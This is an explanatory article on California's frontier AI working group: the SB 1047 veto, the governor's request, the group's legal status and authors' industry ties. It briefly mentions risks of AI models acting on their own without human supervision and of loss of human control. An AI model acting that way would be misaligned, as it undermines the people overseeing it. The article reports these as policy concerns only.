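# California's Joint Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: How It Was Formed and How It Worked

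## SB 1047, its veto, and California's earlier university advisers

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models brought together academic and policy experts to advise California on how to govern the most capable AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom called for the advice on 29 September 2024 and named three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks, and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Newsom's staff still count the report among his main acts on AI. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) credits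 it to "world-leading AI academics and experts".

Newsom asked the experts for advice in the same announcement as his veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large AI models. The reasons he gave for the veto shaped what he asked them to do.

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to build. The same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about medicine. Older systems mostly did one job. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which heard SB 1047 in June of that year, gave the example of Netflix recommending a show after training on its users' viewing habits. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. This complicates drafting a law, which needs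 a measurable threshold to determine which developers it covers.

### What the bill would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered anyone who trained such a model further on additional data, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* reported that no existing model had reached the $100 million mark at the time of the veto, though some experts thought one might within a year.

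The duties were aimed at four kinds of "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other comparably serious harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

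Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol stating how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the Attorney General the full text on request. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, put safeguards in place, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

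From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and this protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Where a violation led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or to an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

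The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations and guidance, and no member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. A separate consortium would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller firms, but only once the legislature had funded it.

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May and, after the Assembly amended it, 30 to 9 on 29 August. The Assembly voted on 28 August. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave that vote as 41 to 9, but the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favor and 16 against.

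### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. Elon Musk endorsed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. In an open letter that KQED quoted, four prominent writers on technology policy called the bill "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the risk. The Assembly privacy committee similarly stressed in its analysis that the bill created no licensing regime and required much the same risk assessments that developers already claimed to carry out.

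Google, Meta, OpenAI, trade associations, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. So did Li. The California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could repair the bill and that the country needed a national approach. OpenAI (2024) argued for federal regulation at more length. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that weapons risks belong to national security, and that states competing with Washington for scarce experts would weaken everyone's capacity to manage those risks. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly true, since Kwon's letter is about who should regulate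 and how regulation might affect the state's economy, and it hardly discusses the bill's duties.

Another objection, more relevant to the working group, concerned the evidence behind the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in the House of Representatives, wrote to the Assembly speaker on 19 August that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem. They argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations SB 1047 would rely on were underdeveloped, so there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They also thought the bill favored speculative dangers over misuse already happening, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography, and would discourage developers from releasing open-source models. They liked parts of the bill, including CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. Researchers quoted by CalChamber (2024) went further and called AI risk forecasting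 unscientific.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started from the same premise but reached a different conclusion. It had asked for changes to an earlier version of the bill, and on 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted many of them. The committee dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that safety practice was still closer to research than to established method. He therefore opposed detailed rules, but he wanted companies to have to write their own safety plans, be honest about them in public, and face liability if the plans were poor, because developers would then invest in the missing science. Much of the dispute over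 SB 1047 was about whether immature evidence is a reason to wait or a reason to impose flexible duties that help to produce evidence.

### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) sided more with the first position but conceded much to the second. The message is more careful than his remark to a business audience earlier in September that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry".

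He first argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or more so. The central question, he wrote, was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing power behind a model or on its actual risks. The argument has some merit. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the bill's computing threshold, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed, so regulators could not have covered a cheap but dangerous model without a new law. But the argument conflicts somewhat with his worry in the same paragraph about curtailing innovation, because a rule that also covered small models would burden many more firms, which Wiener had designed the threshold to avoid.

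Newsom also objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large model performed them. Judging a system by its use makes sense for harms such as discrimination in hiring or errors in medical care, but it fits the bill's own list of harms less well. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability wherever its developer sells it, and the developer is best placed to test for it before release.

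The third argument, which led to the working group, was about evidence. Newsom would not accept a law that lacked the backing of what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of the technology and its abilities. He did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means a study, grounded in data, of how fast AI abilities are growing and where they are heading. He cited forthcoming guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and his own agencies' ongoing risk analyses of critical infrastructure as examples of the approach he preferred. He did not mention that SB 1047 would itself have produced some evidence through the test records, audits and incident reports it required.

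Newsom agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors must face severe and enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the House Democrats about the role of the state. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", particularly if Congress failed to act, provided it was based on empirical evidence and science. This left room for another state law, and exactly a year later he signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53.

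### Reactions

Google, OpenAI and Pelosi thanked the governor, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, and Google said it looked forward to working with his "responsible AI initiative". The bill's supporters attacked both the veto and the governor's reasoning.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener said Newsom's criticisms contradicted one another by faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said that because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had helped to craft the bill, any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the scientists' standing does not show how quickly dangerous capabilities are arriving, and Lofgren and Eshoo had experts of their own. Wiener's objection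 about timing was stronger. He said the governor's office could have raised its criticisms while the legislature still had time to amend the bill, but had not. He added that he looked forward to engaging with the governor's "AI safety working group" in the next session.

The bill's sponsors criticized the veto. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed it on the "enduring power and influence" of a wealthy tech industry. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called it an unnecessary gamble with public safety, given how quickly catastrophic threats might materialize. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the veto message was inconsistent, because Newsom wrote that safety protocols must be adopted while rejecting a bill whose main provision required anyone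 spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow one.

### The executive order and the summit

The university experts Newsom turned to on the day of the veto came from institutions that already worked with his administration. On 6 September 2023 he had signed Executive Order N-12-23 on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Most of the order concerned the state's own use of the technology: guidelines for buying it, training for state workers, and a joint analysis, due by March 2024, of threats to California's energy infrastructure. Newsom cited this work on energy infrastructure in his veto message a year later.

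In section 6 of the State of California's *Executive order* (2023), Newsom directed the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development to pursue a formal partnership with UC Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, where Chayes was dean, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where Li was co-director. The partners were to evaluate the effects of generative AI on California and advise on what the state should do "to advance its leadership in this industry". Section 6 did not mention rules for AI developers. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023) covered regulation under other headings, including a separate process in which the administration would develop policy recommendations with the legislature. Tiffany Lohwater, the Berkeley college's assistant dean,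 described the partnership's work in The Daily Californian's *Newsom issues AI executive order in partnership with CDSS, HAI* (2023) as analysis of the technology's broader effects and a chance for discussion across disciplines.

The order also called for a joint summit in 2024, which the partners held at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in May, the same month the Senate first passed SB 1047. According to Stanford HAI's *Governor Newsom Convenes GenAI Leaders for Landmark Summit* (2024), more than 100 people attended from government, universities, large companies, labor and civic organizations. Panelists discussed the future of work, using AI against climate change, and the infrastructure needed. Speakers came from the chipmaker Nvidia, the software company Databricks, and state and federal agencies. The institute's account mentions no session on catastrophic risk or on the bill. Chayes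 spoke of "a measured approach that incentivizes innovation while ensuring safety", and Li argued for more investment in the public sector.

Four months later, the veto announcement, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), presented the new project as "building on the partnership" that had followed the 2023 order. In their statements, Chayes and Li also welcomed a continued partnership with the state. Cuéllar, whose Carnegie Endowment had no part in the 2023 arrangement, wrote that he looked forward to working with California "to get the balance right".

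## What the governor asked for and what kind of body he created

Newsom made his request to Li, Cuéllar and Chayes in a press release, and no fuller version appears to be public. The three co-leads had to restate the task themselves, and they described it differently in each of three places: a progress update in December 2024, the form they used to collect comments the next spring, and the front of the final report.

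The original wording of the governor's request is in the Office of the Governor of California's release of 29 September 2024, the day of the veto. The co-leads first restated it in the *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024), dated 11 December. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes the comment form and a short passage headed "Origins of the Report".

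| Version | Task | Frontier models | Future path of the technology | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's release, September 2024 | Help California "develop workable guardrails for deploying GenAI" | The focus | A "science-based trajectory analysis" | The task itself |
| Co-leads' update, December 2024 | Help the state "assess GenAI capabilities and potential trajectories" | The focus | Part of the task | For the state to define |
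| Comment form, March 2025 | Prepare a report | The focus | Absent | Absent |
| "Origins of the Report", June 2025 | Prepare a report on the "deployment, use, and governance of generative AI" | Absent | Absent | One part of a wider approach |

Newsom's own sentence combined two tasks of very different scope. Guardrails for deploying generative AI could cover every hospital, bank and school that uses it, while an analysis of where frontier models are heading concerns the few companies that build them. Both tasks came from objections in his veto message. He did not explain how the analysis would lead to the guardrails, set a deadline or mention a report.

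In December the co-leads took on the analysis and left the guardrails to state policymakers, whom their work would "inform". They described guardrails for developing generative AI, whereas Newsom had spoken of deploying it. They also added the aim of fostering innovation, which he had not included in the request itself, though Chayes and Li had both raised it in their statements to his office. They named the Legislature as a recipient alongside the governor and said their draft would include a review of recent research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models. This was a realistic plan for academics with about three months, but reviewing existing research is a smaller job than the trajectory analysis Newsom had described.

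The comment form described the request more narrowly, as one for a report "focusing on frontier models". By June the description had widened again to generative AI in general and no longer mentioned frontier models, although they remained the report's subject. The co-leads gave this broadest description in the same document that listed what they had declined to cover.

The governor's staff never picked up these changes. The California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), which announced the draft, and *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), which announced the final report, repeat the 2024 wording almost exactly, including the trajectory analysis. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, the co-leads gave yet another version, writing in the office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial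 intelligence industry* (2025) that he had called on them "to study how California should properly approach frontier artificial intelligence development".

The group therefore decided its own scope. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the draft's scope to the group's "interpretation of the request" and report that many commenters were unsure of the group's remit. The co-leads wrote in their acknowledgments that they were honored to engage with Newsom and his colleagues on the report, so the two sides presumably talked, but neither has published a letter or memo that settles what the request meant. This makes it harder to accuse Newsom of steering the findings, but it also means that outsiders have no fixed question to check the report against.

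### What the group left out

The executive summary lists three subjects that the report does not cover: the effects of AI on labor and the future of work, the environmental effects of the large data centers that run it, and the full range of ways people can misuse it. The authors based these omissions on the group's "understanding" of what Newsom wanted. His September release only partly supports that reading.

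Newsom announced a separate effort on labor, in which his administration would engage academics to bring together labor stakeholders and companies to discuss the use of generative AI at work. He had also assigned the study of threats to infrastructure to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office was already studying energy with frontier developers, and would turn next to water and then to communications under SB 896, a bill he signed on the day of the veto.

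The governor assigned the environmental effects of data centers to nobody. He had asked the group about the capabilities of frontier models and the risks that come with them, and the group could fairly say that a data center's use of power and water is not a capability. But the group took its account of risks from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts led by Bengio, which lists environmental harm and labor-market disruption among the risks of widespread use.

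Misuse is harder to leave out of a study of "attendant risks", but the report omitted it only in part. It discussed weapons, cyberattacks and scams without listing every kind of misuse. Newsom had also signed 17 bills on generative AI in the 30 days up to the veto, several of them on deepfakes and AI-generated child pornography, so the legislature had already dealt with some of the most common abuses.

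A more important limit was that the report said it did not argue "for or against any particular piece of legislation or regulation", and offered principles that officials "could consider". Newsom had asked for workable guardrails, but a principle such as matching thresholds to a policy's goals does not specify where to set them, so somebody else would have to write the guardrails. Taking no position kept the co-leads out of the next fight over a Wiener bill, after Li had publicly opposed the last one, and let people on either side use the report.

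### No order, statute or budget

Newsom "asked" for help, and no executive order for the working group has come to light. The release that announced the project cites no order, statute, appointment letter or contract, and neither does the final report's account of the project's origins. By contrast, Newsom signed an order in 2023 to direct state agencies' work on generative AI. The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* set named agencies tasks with dates, and gave four of them 60 days to draft a report on how the state might use the technology itself.

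The group's nearest thing to a legal basis is section 6 of the 2023 order, the source of the partnership with Berkeley and Stanford. Li welcomed the new project as a continuation "through Governor Newsom's Executive Order on GenAI". But section 6 instructs agencies and does not mention frontier models or an advisory body, and the 2024 release did not assign any agency a role in the experts' work.

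In December 2025 Newsom launched the California Innovation Council, made up largely of technology-policy experts from outside government. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025) lists its members under four working groups and names the state offices that lead each one, such as the Business, Consumer Services and Housing Agency for the group on fraud. The announcement cites no executive order creating the council either, but the public can see from it which office to ask about each group, whereas Newsom's staff named no office in charge of the earlier group on frontier models.

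Outsiders could easily mistake whose project it was. Stanford HAI posted the December update on its own website. Gill (2025) told computing researchers in *California Seeks Feedback on Draft Report Guiding Oversight of AI Frontier Models* that "the state of California" was soliciting comments, but gave a contact address for the group that ended in .org, not the state's own domain. CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, counted the draft among documents "produced by the state of California". By 2026 the Office of the Governor of California was crediting Newsom with "commissioning a report".

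The published documents show no payment, though that last phrase suggests a client and a fee. The governor's releases mention no budget, and in the final report the co-leads thanked their reviewers without naming a funder. They wrote that scholars from their institutions had helped them "in their own, independent capacity". Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie probably bore most of the cost by paying those scholars their usual salaries, but neither the group nor the governor's office confirmed this in the documents.

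### Open meetings and public records

The group's legal form also determined how much of its work the public had a right to see. California's open-meeting law for state bodies, the Bagley-Keene Act, requires them to announce the time, place and topics of their meetings and to let the public attend and speak. According to the California Attorney General's *Open Meeting Act Guide* (2026), a majority of members may not deliberate privately, even through a chain of emails or calls. If the Act had covered the three co-leads as a body, no two of them could have discussed the substance of the report by phone, because two would have been a majority.

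The Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act very probably did not cover the working group. The State of California's *Government Code section 11121* applies the Act to bodies created by statute, bodies that exercise authority delegated by another state body, advisory committees that a state body sets up by formal action, and "every commission created by executive order". No statute created the working group, no state body delegated authority to it, and the governor is a single official, not a state body that could set up an advisory committee. The Act also covers a group if a state body helps to fund it and one of that body's members sits on it as an official representative. Chayes worked at a public university but took part as an individual scholar, not as its official representative.

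That leaves executive orders, which lawmakers added to the definition in 1980. Two years earlier, after voters passed Proposition 13, the governor had created a Commission on Government Reform by executive order to recommend changes to taxes and spending. The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyer, advised that the commission did not have to meet in public because no statute had created it, and lawmakers changed the definition to close that gap. The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992) recounts this history. In that opinion, the Attorney General concluded that a task force of private citizens, appointed by the state insurance commissioner to advise on policy, did not have to meet in public because it advised a single officer. The Attorney General also described an executive order as "a formal written directive of the Governor" that guides subordinate officers.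 A press release requesting help from three people outside the administration does not easily fit that description.

There is some case for applying the Act to the group. A governor, not an insurance commissioner, asked for it, and the Attorney General had read the 1980 amendment as aimed at commissions that the governor appoints. Under the 2026 guide, the Act also covers a committee created by a department head if an executive order from the governor directed its creation. Section 6 of the 2023 order could be read as doing this. That argument is weak because section 6 called for a partnership and a summit, not a committee, but no court ruling on the group's status has come to light.

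On this reading, a commission created by a governor's signed order must meet in public, but a group formed at his informal request need not, so the working group did not have to give the public notices or agendas. Nothing suggests that Newsom chose the informal route for that reason, and few people would want scholars to write a report in public session.

The Public Records Act works differently because it depends on who holds a document. It lets anyone request records from state and local agencies. Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment are private, but Berkeley is a public university and the governor's office also answers requests, so correspondence between his staff and the co-leads might be obtainable from either. No published request about the group has turned up. In a November 2025 letter on an unrelated matter, the California Governor's Office (2025) told a requester that it does not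 ordinarily keep old calendars for former employees, so some records from the autumn of 2024 may already be gone. The working group promised commenters that it would not publish their individual responses, which would have been harder for a state agency to promise.

### Scholarship, not policy

The December update ended with a disclaimer that the work was scholarship by the co-leads and did "not represent the positions of their institutions". The group repeated it with small changes on the comment form and in the final report, and by June it covered every contributor. Universities routinely use such language because professors publish under their own names and the institution rarely takes a side. The disclaimer meant that Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie had not approved anything in the report and had no duty to defend it.

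It fits poorly with what two of the co-leads wrote in September 2024. Chayes promised that her college "stands at the ready" to provide science and policy recommendations, and Li also wrote on her institute's behalf. The governor's staff continued to introduce all three co-leads by their posts, so the project benefited from their institutions' standing without having the institutions' agreement.

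Neither Newsom nor the Legislature had to adopt the report or even reply to it. SB 896, by contrast, requires the Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats to infrastructure and send the Legislature a summary. The working group's advice carried weight because Newsom had just vetoed a bill for lack of evidence. He would have found it awkward to reject, on the same ground, a bill that followed the findings of experts he had picked himself.

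### The timetable

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published an update in December 2024, ten weeks after the governor's request. The group promised a first draft in the first quarter of 2025, then "a series of stakeholder activities", and a final report by summer. It met both deadlines, releasing the draft on 18 March and the final report on 17 June, the month given on the comment form. Comments on the draft closed on 8 April.

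The legislature did not wait for the final report. When the draft appeared, lawmakers already had 30 AI bills before them, and Wiener's office was considering which of the draft's recommendations to put into SB 53, CalMatters reported. The Senate passed the bill on 28 May, according to *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Johnson, McMurrough and colleagues, 2025), a summary by a group of lawyers. Senators had only the draft when they voted, nearly three weeks before the final report. But the Assembly still had to act, and Wiener told reporters after the June release that his office was still choosing among the recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025). He had the summer to amend the bill before Newsom signed it on 29 September. In 2024 both houses had finished with SB 1047 by the end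 of August, so a report released in the autumn of 2025 would probably have come too late to affect that year's legislation.

The final report appeared while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the governor's staff presented it as a response to Washington. The report itself did not address the proposal, beyond encouraging states to coordinate with other governments to spare companies conflicting rules.

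A fixed date suited legislators better than it suited a technology that was changing while the group wrote. In June, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on two of the gravest risks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, had grown even since the March draft. Newsom had asked for an analysis of the technology's trajectory but made no provision for keeping it up to date. The co-leads had promised only an open call for further comments and ideas for partnership. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year.

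## Who led the group and who wrote the report

The three co-leads were a computer scientist with a start-up, a former state supreme court justice, and a mathematician who had run research laboratories for Microsoft. Another 20 scholars worked on the report under them. Newsom named only the co-leads, and the other scholars came from the co-leads' institutions, so his choice largely determined who wrote the report.

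### Fei-Fei Li

Li became known for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used to train and compare programs that recognize objects. Her team cleaned and labeled 15 million images, according to Huxiu's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), an interview on a Chinese technology news site, and in 2012 the collection set off the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's models. She later served as chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, according to CalMatters. In September 2024 she was co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The program for that spring's AI summit, Stanford HAI's *Joint California Summit on Generative AI*, listed her as on leave from her computer science professorship.

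Goldman (2024), in *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game*, reported in May that Li was building a company. The company, World Labs, makes AI models that generate and interpret three-dimensional spaces, and it had raised $230 million by the day the governor vetoed SB 1047. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called Li a "vocal opponent" of the bill who had argued in a Fortune op-ed that it was well-intended but would harm American innovation.

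Li supported some government roles in AI. At the May summit, she called for public investment and said AI should be "human-centered and benevolent", according to Stanford HAI. In the interview Huxiu published two years later, she wanted legal scholars, ethicists, policymakers and engineers to work together on defenses against deepfakes, and she again asked for public resources for universities. These remarks suggest she wanted the state to provide funding and bring people together at least as much as she wanted it to regulate.

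Li's commercial ties have grown since the report. World Labs began a technical partnership with the chip designer AMD in 2025, the year the working group published its findings. In February 2026, World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in new funding from investors that included AMD and its rival Nvidia. On 28 September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join AMD, where Li would become an executive vice president and chief scientist. Huxiu reported a price of about $8.2 billion in AMD stock. World Labs expected the deal to close by the end of the year if regulators approved it. The two companies also plan to offer openly available models, so Li's next employer will have a direct interest in how governments treat such models.

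### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar

Cuéllar sat on the California Supreme Court from 2015 to 2021, according to California Compute, an unofficial website, and then became president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institution that works mainly on foreign policy. Before joining the court, he taught law at Stanford and directed its institute for international studies. He also served in the Clinton, Obama and Biden administrations, including as special assistant to President Obama for justice and regulatory policy. Of the three co-leads, he knew the most about how agencies and courts apply laws.

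He was interested in AI before the appointment. Anthropic, which later hired him, says he wrote judicial opinions on technology and privacy and organized classes on AI at Stanford's law school for several years before 2024. He also sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing. He appears to have taken no public side on SB 1047. In his statement on the day of the veto, he talked about getting the balance right without supporting or opposing the bill.

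Cuéllar's outside posts were mostly at large nonprofit institutions. He chairs the board of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and sits on the Harvard Corporation, one of the university's governing boards. Anthropic's two announcements about him mention no company post before 2026, but a company's profile of a new colleague may leave things out.

On 21 January 2026, seven months after the final report, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders. This was his first post with Anthropic. Trustees may hold no financial stake in the company. The announcement presented his work on the California group as one of his qualifications and named Li, but not Chayes, as his fellow leader.

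He held the trust seat for about six months. He left Carnegie in July 2026 and gave up the seat to join Anthropic, which named him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August, Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions*. He manages the company's relations with the U.S. government and with other countries where it is expanding. In January he had planned to return to Stanford after Carnegie and run two of its programs, so he probably decided to join Anthropic after that. The group's advice concerned developers such as Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 in 2025.

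### Jennifer Tour Chayes

Chayes is a mathematician who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, before leading research at Microsoft for more than 20 years. She founded and managed three laboratories there, in New England, New York City and Montreal, and rose to technical fellow, according to *Jennifer Chayes*, a profile by the University of California research center CITRIS. She then became dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society, and held that post when Newsom called on her. Her laboratories were interdisciplinary, and she had far more experience than the other two in managing research inside a large technology company.

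Chayes does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047 either, but she had spoken about the dangers of AI. At the May 2024 summit, Newsom interviewed her and Li on stage and asked whether AI could make that year's election the last free and fair one. Chayes thought it possible and Li agreed about the threat to democracy, according to Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*. That worry was about tools people already had, so it was closer to the abuses that Lofgren and Eshoo wanted lawmakers to put first than to the weapons and cyberattacks in Wiener's bill. Newsom had therefore appeared in public with two of the three co-leads four months before he named them.

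Chayes is the only one of the three still in her 2024 post. She signed the opening letter of UC Berkeley CDSS's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) as dean and wrote that the college was proud of its work to keep AI safe. She appears to have taken no job with an AI company since the working group's report.

### The 20 people under the co-leads

The final report lists its authors in four tiers. The co-leads come first, followed by two lead writers, five senior advisers, and a writing and editing group of 13.

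| Tier | Stanford | UC Berkeley | Carnegie Endowment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-leads | Fei-Fei Li | Jennifer Tour Chayes | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 3 |
| Lead writers | Rishi Bommasani | None | Scott Singer | 2 |
| Senior advisers | Daniel Ho, Percy Liang | Dawn Song, Joseph Gonzalez | Jonathan Zittrain (also Harvard) | 5 |
| Writing and editing group | Ruth Appel, Sarah Cen, A. Feder Cooper, Elena Cryst, Lindsey Gailmard, Anka Reuel, Drew Spence, Alexander Wan, Angelina Wang, Daniel Zhang | Meredith Lee, Inioluwa Deborah Raji | Ian Klaus | 13 |
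| Total | 14 | 5 | 4 | 23 |

Fourteen of the 23 authors were from Stanford, including 10 of the 13 in the writing and editing group. None of the lead writers were from Berkeley. The senior advisers were more evenly spread, with two each from Stanford and Berkeley and one from Carnegie. Of these five, Ho and Zittrain are law professors, and Liang, Song and Gonzalez are computer scientists. No author is listed as affiliated with a company, labor union, advocacy group or state agency.

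Bommasani worked at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Singer at Carnegie. The recommended citation lists them first, then the writing and editing group in alphabetical order, then the senior advisers, and finally the co-leads. Computer science papers often use this order, with the main writers first and their supervisors last. If the group followed that convention, Bommasani and Singer did more of the drafting than the three co-leads, whose names attracted the press. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* does not confirm this, and its title page lists the co-leads first.

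Accounts differ on who did what. *California Reframes AI Regulations*, a summary written for AI practitioners, says Bommasani and Singer "led the effort". Bommasani and colleagues say the other scholars "aided" the co-leads. Both may be accurate, since one person can direct a report and another can write it, but there is little evidence of how far the text reflects Li's or Cuéllar's views.

The group disclosed the most about the writing and editing tier. Its members' contributions "varied" and included initial drafting, editorial review and analysis of the feedback, but the report does not identify which of the 13 people did which task. The opening pages do not describe the senior advisers' work or explain how the co-leads chose their colleagues, but they credit the co-leads with asking for feedback on the draft, which experts outside the author list had already reviewed.

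Many scientific journals ask authors to state who did what and to declare any financial interests. Policy reports need not follow journal rules, but the authors called this one "scholarly work". Its opening pages contain no statement of interests, and its table of contents lists none. The opening pages identify Li as co-director of the institute at Stanford, without mentioning World Labs. The co-leads' December 2024 update also introduced her by her Stanford post.

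### Industry ties and the vetoed bill

On the day of the veto, KQED wrote that the state would work with "several industry experts", naming Li, and added in the next sentence that she had opposed the bill. Brice also mentioned her opposition alongside her start-up's funding. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), published a day later, reported that the veto added to criticism that Newsom sided too often with Meta, Google and other powerful companies. The newspaper traced his friendships in the industry to his years in San Francisco politics. Larry Page, a founder of Google, was on the guest list for his 2008 wedding.

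Together, these reports amount to an argument against the panel. A governor with friends in the industry had vetoed a bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed, then given the next step to a group whose best-known member had fought the same bill and was running an AI company. Tech Policy Press later published a harsher version of this argument, in which a critic compared the creation of the working group to a tactic of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which long answered calls for regulation by asking for more study.

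The objection combines a complaint about money with a complaint about opinion, and the two are not equally strong. The complaint about money applies unevenly to the three co-leads. Li had a company, while Chayes had a long career at Microsoft but had left for a public university. Nothing in Cuéllar's published record before 2026 makes him an industry figure, so KQED's label fits him poorly.

Even in Li's case, SB 1047 would probably have placed no duties on World Labs. The company had raised $230 million in total and would have had to spend more than two-fifths of that on a single model to reach the bill's cost threshold. The lower threshold for further training of somebody else's very large model was unlikely to matter, because World Labs was building its own. Li did have a broader interest in the industry's prospects and in keeping investors willing to fund it. Many AI researchers in California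 share that interest to some degree, including some who supported the bill.

The complaint about opinion is harder to answer. Li was entitled to oppose SB 1047, and her reasons may have been entirely scientific. But Newsom could have paired her with an eminent scientist who had supported the bill, such as Hinton or Bengio. As far as the public record shows, Li was the only one of his three co-leads who had taken a position on it, and because she agreed with the governor, the panel was likely to arouse suspicion.

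Newsom also set no public rule about conflicts of interest. Li might have passed even the test that SB 1047 set for members of its Board of Frontier Models, because the bill probably would not have covered World Labs. Applying a rule like that to the advisers, or just publishing their interests, would have been easy and would have let readers judge for themselves.

### The replies, and the draft as a test

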